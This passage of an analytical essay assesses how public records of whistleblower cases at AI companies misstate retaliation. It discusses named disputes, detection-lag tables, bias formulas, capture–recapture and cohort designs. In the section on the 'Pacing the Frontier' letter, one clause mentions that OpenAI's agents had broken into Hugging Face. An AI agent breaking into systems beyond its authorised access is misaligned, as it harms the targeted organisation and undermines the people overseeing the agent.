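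His case shows that a named employee can criticise a large AI company in public and keep his job. AIWI's summary doesn't cover his pay, his performance reviews or how his managers treated him, so he may still have faced retaliation.

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September 2026, forfeited his unvested shares by leaving. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been there for four months and that staff must stay for six before any shares vest. Forfeiting unvested shares is a normal result of leaving early, so it isn't retaliation. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards systems that could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

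No punishment of Coxon has been reported. He had already quit, so Anthropic could not fire him, but it could have threatened him over confidentiality or given him a bad reference. The reaction of a colleague who stayed is better evidence of how the company treats dissent. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right and put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

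Hubinger's position wasn't very risky by then, or soon became safer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also said Anthropic was "trying its best", and that within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development. Because Hubinger agreed with Amodei, his case is weak evidence of whether Anthropic tolerates disagreement.

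The content of these warnings may matter as much as the character of the companies. Coxon and Hubinger could describe the danger of AI in general without revealing anything confidential. Jones had a specific complaint, but he could demonstrate it with a product the public already used. Korbak and Balesni were worried about designs that OpenAI considered among its most valuable secrets, and they could hardly explain the problem to an outside expert without coming close to describing those designs.

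## How far public cases understate the true number

The disputes at OpenAI, xAI and Meta are cases that came to public attention. Researchers in other fields have calculated retaliation rates from collections of such cases, and a few have tried to estimate how many cases those collections miss.

### Retaliation against famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker took their 30 whistleblowers from lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from news articles and interviews. They give a range of 57 to 67% (17 to 20 cases) because gaps in those sources left three cases unsettled.

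The range of 17 to 20 cases out of 30 doesn't account for chance. The Wilson formula, used earlier for the invented survey of AI staff, gives 39% to 73% for 17 cases and 49% to 81% for 20. Allowing for both chance and the uncertain count, the rate among notable whistleblowers could be from about 39% to 81%.

Even that range describes only people who appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only successful tips, so it omits whistleblowers who were ignored. It also has few people who sought anonymity, only 13%, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the sampling and partly to the stress that whistleblowers are under. A fifth of the cases came from the intelligence sector, including three from the National Security Agency, and at least a third of the whistleblowers were executives.

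Beri and Baker defend the sample by noting that it matches broader studies in two respects. Whistleblowers usually act at least partly from moral motives, and they turn to outsiders as the process goes on. Neither match helps much here, because whistleblowers with typical motives could still have very unusual outcomes.

The definition of retaliation is also broad. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37%, while unjust dismissal accounted for 20 to 30%. The dismissal figure is the better comparison for the disputed dismissals at AI companies.

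*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who exposed each of the 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of them, and ten of those employees concealed their identities. Of the 17 whose names were public, 14 (82%) had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or been given very different duties afterwards.

That is a higher rate than Beri and Baker's, but it is based on even fewer people, and the Wilson range is 59% to 94%. Some of the 14 are also poor examples of retaliation. One was a vice-president of HealthSouth, a hospital company, who received a 27-month prison sentence. Another was a newly appointed chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to disclose its problems and was running a different company within a year.

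The economists also warned of a bias in the opposite direction. People who speak up are presumably those who expect to lose the least, so their losses tend to be smaller than an average colleague's would have been. Nobody has quantified how much this lowers the measured rate or how much fame raises it.

### Cases that surface late

A list of known cases is also out of date when it comes out. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed whistleblowing incidents at the companies in its safety index. The only incident it listed at xAI was a leak about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to help train Grok. The list included no dismissals at xAI.

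Devin Kim sued xAI on 9 June 2026, alleging that it had fired him two months earlier for raising safety concerns about Grok (Barrientos, *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*; Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). The institute published its next edition in July, but it had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the xAI entry still included only the leak.

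The November list did include a new case at Google, brought by William Huesman, an enterprise sales director in its cloud business. According to Human Resources Director's *Google faces lawsuit claiming White exec was blacklisted after reporting intoxicated supervisor*, he resigned in February 2024 and sued on 3 November 2025. He says his supervisor was often drunk at work and made racial remarks, and that he himself suffered for complaining. Bloomberg Law's *Google Executive Sues After Resigning, Alleges Anti-White Bias* (2025) reports that he also alleges a racially hostile workplace, and that Google didn't immediately comment. His complaint is unrelated to AI, and most of what he describes had happened by the time he left, almost two years before the list came out.

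The delays vary widely, even among the handful of cases that have surfaced:

| Person | Left the company | Dispute became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang (OpenAI) | About 1 October 2026 | October 2026 | About a week |
| Robert Gruendel (Figure AI) | September 2025 | November 2025 | About two months |
| Attaullah Baig (Meta) | February 2025 | September 2025 | About seven months |
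| Devin Kim (xAI) | September 2025 | June 2026 | Nearly nine months |
| William Huesman (Google) | February 2024 | November 2025 | More than 20 months |

The median delay before a case becomes public is about seven months in the table, but the typical delay is probably longer, because a case that began in 2024 and takes four years to surface can't be in the table yet.

Cases that become public late distort trends. Suppose that four dismissals from each year eventually become public, two in the same year and two in the next. At the end of 2026, a chart of known cases by year of dismissal would show four for 2024, four for 2025 and two for 2026. Retaliation would seem to have halved in 2026 although the number of dismissals had not changed.

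Delays before cases become public can also affect companies' grades. One of the Future of Life Institute's marks of good practice is that a company has had no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. If that period runs from the event, most of it has passed by the time a case like Huesman's becomes public, and his would have stopped counting within four months of his lawsuit.

The July 2026 edition added three people. Two of their cases concern AI, and only one concerns product safety. The first person is the OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode". The second is an engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind, who claims in a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. The third, Victoria Woodall, worked in sales for Google in Britain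 and had reported a manager for making sexual boasts to clients.

Lists can also miss public cases. Baig sued Meta in September 2025 and several news outlets covered the suit, but neither edition's account of Meta includes him. The institute may have thought WhatsApp's data security had too little to do with AI, though Huesman's complaint had even less.

### From a hundred concerns to one public case

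An invented company shows how a small public record can give a wrong count and a wrong rate at the same time:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Raise a concern | 100 |
| Suffer retaliation | 30 |
| Seek help from a support organisation | 10 |
| Sue | 3 |
| Become publicly known | 1 |

The public knows of only one person out of 30. That person, the only known whistleblower, suffered retaliation, so the rate among known cases is 100%, while the true rate is 30%. The public record therefore understates the number of people the company retaliated against and overstates the share of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation.

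The distortion in the rate follows a formula. Let r be the true retaliation rate, a the chance that a punished whistleblower becomes publicly known, and b the chance that an unpunished one does:

**rate among known cases = r × a ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × b)**

In the invented company, a is 1 in 30 and b is zero. When b is zero, the public rate is 100% whatever r is, so it would be the same whether the company had punished two people or ninety. The public rate is correct when a and b are equal, however few cases become public.

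The formula can also run backwards. Suppose that 60% of known whistleblowers suffered retaliation, which is inside Beri and Baker's range. The true rate then depends on how much more likely punished whistleblowers are to become known:

| Chance that a punished whistleblower becomes known, compared with an unpunished one | True rate if the public rate is 60% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 75% |
| Equally likely | 60% |
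| Three times as likely | 33% |
| Ten times as likely | 13% |

The lower rows seem more likely, since a dismissal makes news and a polite hearing doesn't. But the top row could apply to a company that buys silence. If everyone it pushes out signs a secret settlement, while critics it didn't punish are free to talk, the public rate of retaliation will be too low. OpenAI's old exit agreements covered everyone who left with vested shares, so they would have been more likely to hide the case of a punished employee who left than that of an unpunished one who stayed.

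The estimate of 30 punished people for every public case is too uncertain to give a reliable total, because it comes from multiplying three guesses: that a third of punished people seek help, that three in ten of those sue, and that one lawsuit in three becomes publicly known. Doubling all three shares would lower the estimate to fewer than four people per public case, and halving them would raise it to 240.

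Few real figures exist for the steps between retaliation and a public case. The Signals Network supported 79 people in 2025 and had one public case among them, but this is a poor guide to how often retaliation becomes public, since not all 79 had necessarily suffered it. Some people also skip steps, as the three OpenAI researchers did when they went straight to social media.

One public case can involve retaliation against several people. In 2021 an employee of the Chinese company Alibaba accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, and Alibaba later dismissed her for "spreading false information". According to the Future of Life Institute, it also dismissed ten colleagues who had spread the news inside the company. The institute lists this as one case, but if all the dismissals were retaliation, it affected eleven people.

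### Mistaken claims and heavy press coverage

Some public cases shouldn't be counted as retaliation. Woodall told a London tribunal that Google had made her redundant because she reported her manager, whom it later sacked for gross misconduct. Google said the redundancy was part of an ordinary restructuring. The judge dismissed all three of her claims, including whistleblowing. The institute's list still includes her case, with the result noted, so a simple count of its entries would overcount. A claim can fail for legal reasons even when the employee is right about what happened, but a tribunal's ruling after hearing both sides is better evidence than the accusation alone.

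Employees can also be sincerely wrong about the order of events. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful-dismissal suits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, but couldn't tell whether the company had fired the person for complaining internally or the person had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. Beri and Baker found a grudge in at least a third of their cases. A grudge doesn't make a report false, and retaliation is a common cause of grudges, but it does mean that when a dismissal and a disclosure happen close together, either could have come first.

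Mistaken claims are less of a problem for a count of retaliation cases than for a rate. Suppose the press has reported on 12 whistleblowers at AI companies, 10 say they suffered retaliation, and four of those 10 are mistaken. The rate among known cases falls from 83% to 50%. The count falls from 10 to six, but if there are two hidden cases for each of those six, the true number is 18, so 10 was still too low. Mistaken claims can't outnumber the publicly known cases, but that limit doesn't apply to hidden cases.

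Press coverage is a stronger reason to think that a smaller share of cases stays hidden in AI than elsewhere. Reporters follow frontier companies closely, and the companies' well-known researchers have large audiences. The dismissal of someone as prominent as Korbak, Balesni or Wang may be unlikely to stay secret unless they want it to.

Retaliation is less likely to become public when it happens to a contractor who labels data, or to a junior engineer who signs a settlement and moves to another city, than when it happens to someone famous. Coverage also varies by company. The Future of Life Institute has "no public or media record" of any incident at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the news reports it cites for other companies come mostly from British and American outlets. Multiplying public cases by a single number for the whole industry would therefore overestimate retaliation against famous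 people and underestimate it for nearly everyone else.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Economists have found one convincing way to count hidden wrongdoing, which is to study an event that happens to expose it. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. So did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists.

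The method compares two groups. In the years before the scandal, were Andersen's clients any more dishonest than other companies? The economists checked eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting and found no sign that they were. They then looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, and at how many came to light in each group. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and if the extra scrutiny caught everything at the former Andersen clients, then:

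**share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients**

In an example with invented figures, if investigators exposed fraud at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny must have caught about a third of the fraud.

Economists' best estimate is that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. The share varied by measure: 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered, 34% for accounting restatements, 47% for all securities fraud and 52% for Securities and Exchange Commission actions over a company's accounts. The true share is probably lower, because the new auditors surely missed some frauds. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies settle such cases before a verdict.

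The one-third figure for accounting fraud can't be applied to retaliation, because auditors, short sellers and regulators look for accounting fraud for a living, and nobody does the same for sidelined researchers. The study's design could still be used to measure retaliation. It needs a group of companies whose records suddenly open for a reason unrelated to how they treat staff, and a similar group whose records stay closed.

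No such event has happened in the AI industry so far. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, or a subpoena from Congress, might reveal internal emails, but the authorities would have chosen OpenAI because they already suspected it of something. OpenAI's release of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms in 2024 comes closer, because it freed everyone at once. But it allowed people to speak without requiring them to, and it followed a scandal about the thing being measured.

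There are also too few frontier AI companies for this method to give a reliable estimate. There are about six, whereas the economists compared 483 Andersen clients with 1,792 other companies. If a shock exposed four cases at three of the AI companies while one case surfaced at the other three, with similar numbers of staff, the estimate would be that 25% of cases normally surface. One more case in the second group would double that estimate to 50%.

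A wider study of American employers could use the 2022 law that lets people with sexual harassment claims stay out of arbitration. Researchers could count retaliation suits that included such a claim before and after the law, and compare them with other retaliation suits. If suits with a harassment claim tripled while the others stayed level, arbitration had probably been keeping about two-thirds of such cases out of public view. Two-thirds would be a high estimate, because some of the rise would come from workers who added a weak harassment claim to get into open court. The study would also miss retaliation that stays hidden for reasons other than arbitration.

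### Matching overlapping lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. If a third of the second batch do, the first catch must have been about a third of all the fish. Statisticians call this capture–recapture, and they use it on people by matching lists of names.

Imagine that support organisations know of 12 people who suffered retaliation at AI companies, and that court records and newspapers yield 10. Four people are on both lists. The public sources have found four of the 12 that the support organisations know about, or a third, so if they find a third of everyone, the total is 10 ÷ ⅓, or 30. The general formula is:

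**estimated total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both**

Together the two lists name 18 different people, which leaves an estimated 12 whom neither list has found.

The estimate works only if being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other. Support organisations send whistleblowers to lawyers, which makes the hidden group look smaller than it is. Psst, for example, found Baig the lawyer for his lawsuit. If two of the four people on both lists had sued only because of such a referral, then without referrals the public list would have had eight names, the overlap would have been two, and the estimate would have been 12 × 8 ÷ 2, or 48.

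Some people never appear on any list, such as those who sign a settlement, tell nobody and change careers. Matching lists can't find them, and adding a third list wouldn't change that, though it would help researchers see which pairs of lists overlap more than they should.

The existing lists can't be used this way, because the calculation divides by the number of people on both lists, which is zero. AIWI's library has six named whistleblowers, and the Future of Life Institute's two recent editions name a handful of people. The lists don't overlap because AIWI chose cases about AI safety, while the institute included harassment and office disputes. Both also rely on the press, so they would suit this method poorly even if they used the same criteria.

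The two sources would need to cover the same companies and years, and to share the retaliation field and random client codes described earlier. Support organisations' case files and OSHA's unpublished complaint records would be a better pair than two collections of news stories. Even then, The Signals Network supported only about nine technology workers in 2025, so the overlap might be one or two people, and each would greatly change the estimated total.

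### Following everyone who signed a letter

The methods above start with people who suffered retaliation and try to estimate how many others there were. A cohort study instead starts with everyone who spoke up, before anything has happened to them, and follows them all. The denominator is therefore complete from the first day and includes people whose managers responded well.

Public letters already provide such lists. On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

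akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. A researcher could check the public career profiles of those 867 a year later, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs at the same companies who hadn't signed.

The study would have to make the comparison company by company, because the signatories are spread unevenly. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's had signed. He also noticed that xAI was conspicuously absent, so the study would provide no evidence about xAI, the company Kim is suing.

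Even 867 people may be too few to detect modest retaliation. If 15% of comparable employees leave their jobs in a normal year, the share who leave could differ between two groups of 867 by about 3.4 percentage points, or 29 people, through chance alone. If the companies forced out a dozen signatories in total, the study would probably miss it. Career profiles would also reveal only departures, so a researcher who kept her job but lost her project would look like one who was doing well.

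A larger problem is that signing this letter carried little risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Employees who publicly agree with their bosses aren't testing how the company treats dissent, so a low rate of retaliation against them would be unsurprising. About a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous, compared with six of the 13 people behind the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which criticised the companies' contracts. The difference may reflect the lower risk of signing this letter.

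OpenAI fired Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", about nine weeks after the letter appeared. In a cohort study, her departure would be one among perhaps a hundred, and researchers couldn't tell from career profiles that she hadn't resigned to join a start-up. They would have to ask people why they left, and as in any survey, some wouldn't respond.

A letter that pressed the signatories' own employers would make a better test. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one with nearly a thousand names, which urged both companies to resist US military pressure to loosen the limits on its use of their models. Many people may have signed both this letter and the one about pacing, but those who signed only one could be compared. If Google and OpenAI treat staff who contradict them worse than staff who agree with them, those who signed only the military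 letter should leave sooner or wait longer for promotion than those who signed only the pacing letter.

People who signed anonymously can't be tracked, and they may have had the most to fear. Signatories can ask to have their names removed from a public list, so a name that was on the 28 July copy but is no longer on the letter's website might be a sign of pressure. Anyone whose name has disappeared this way would be worth calling privately.
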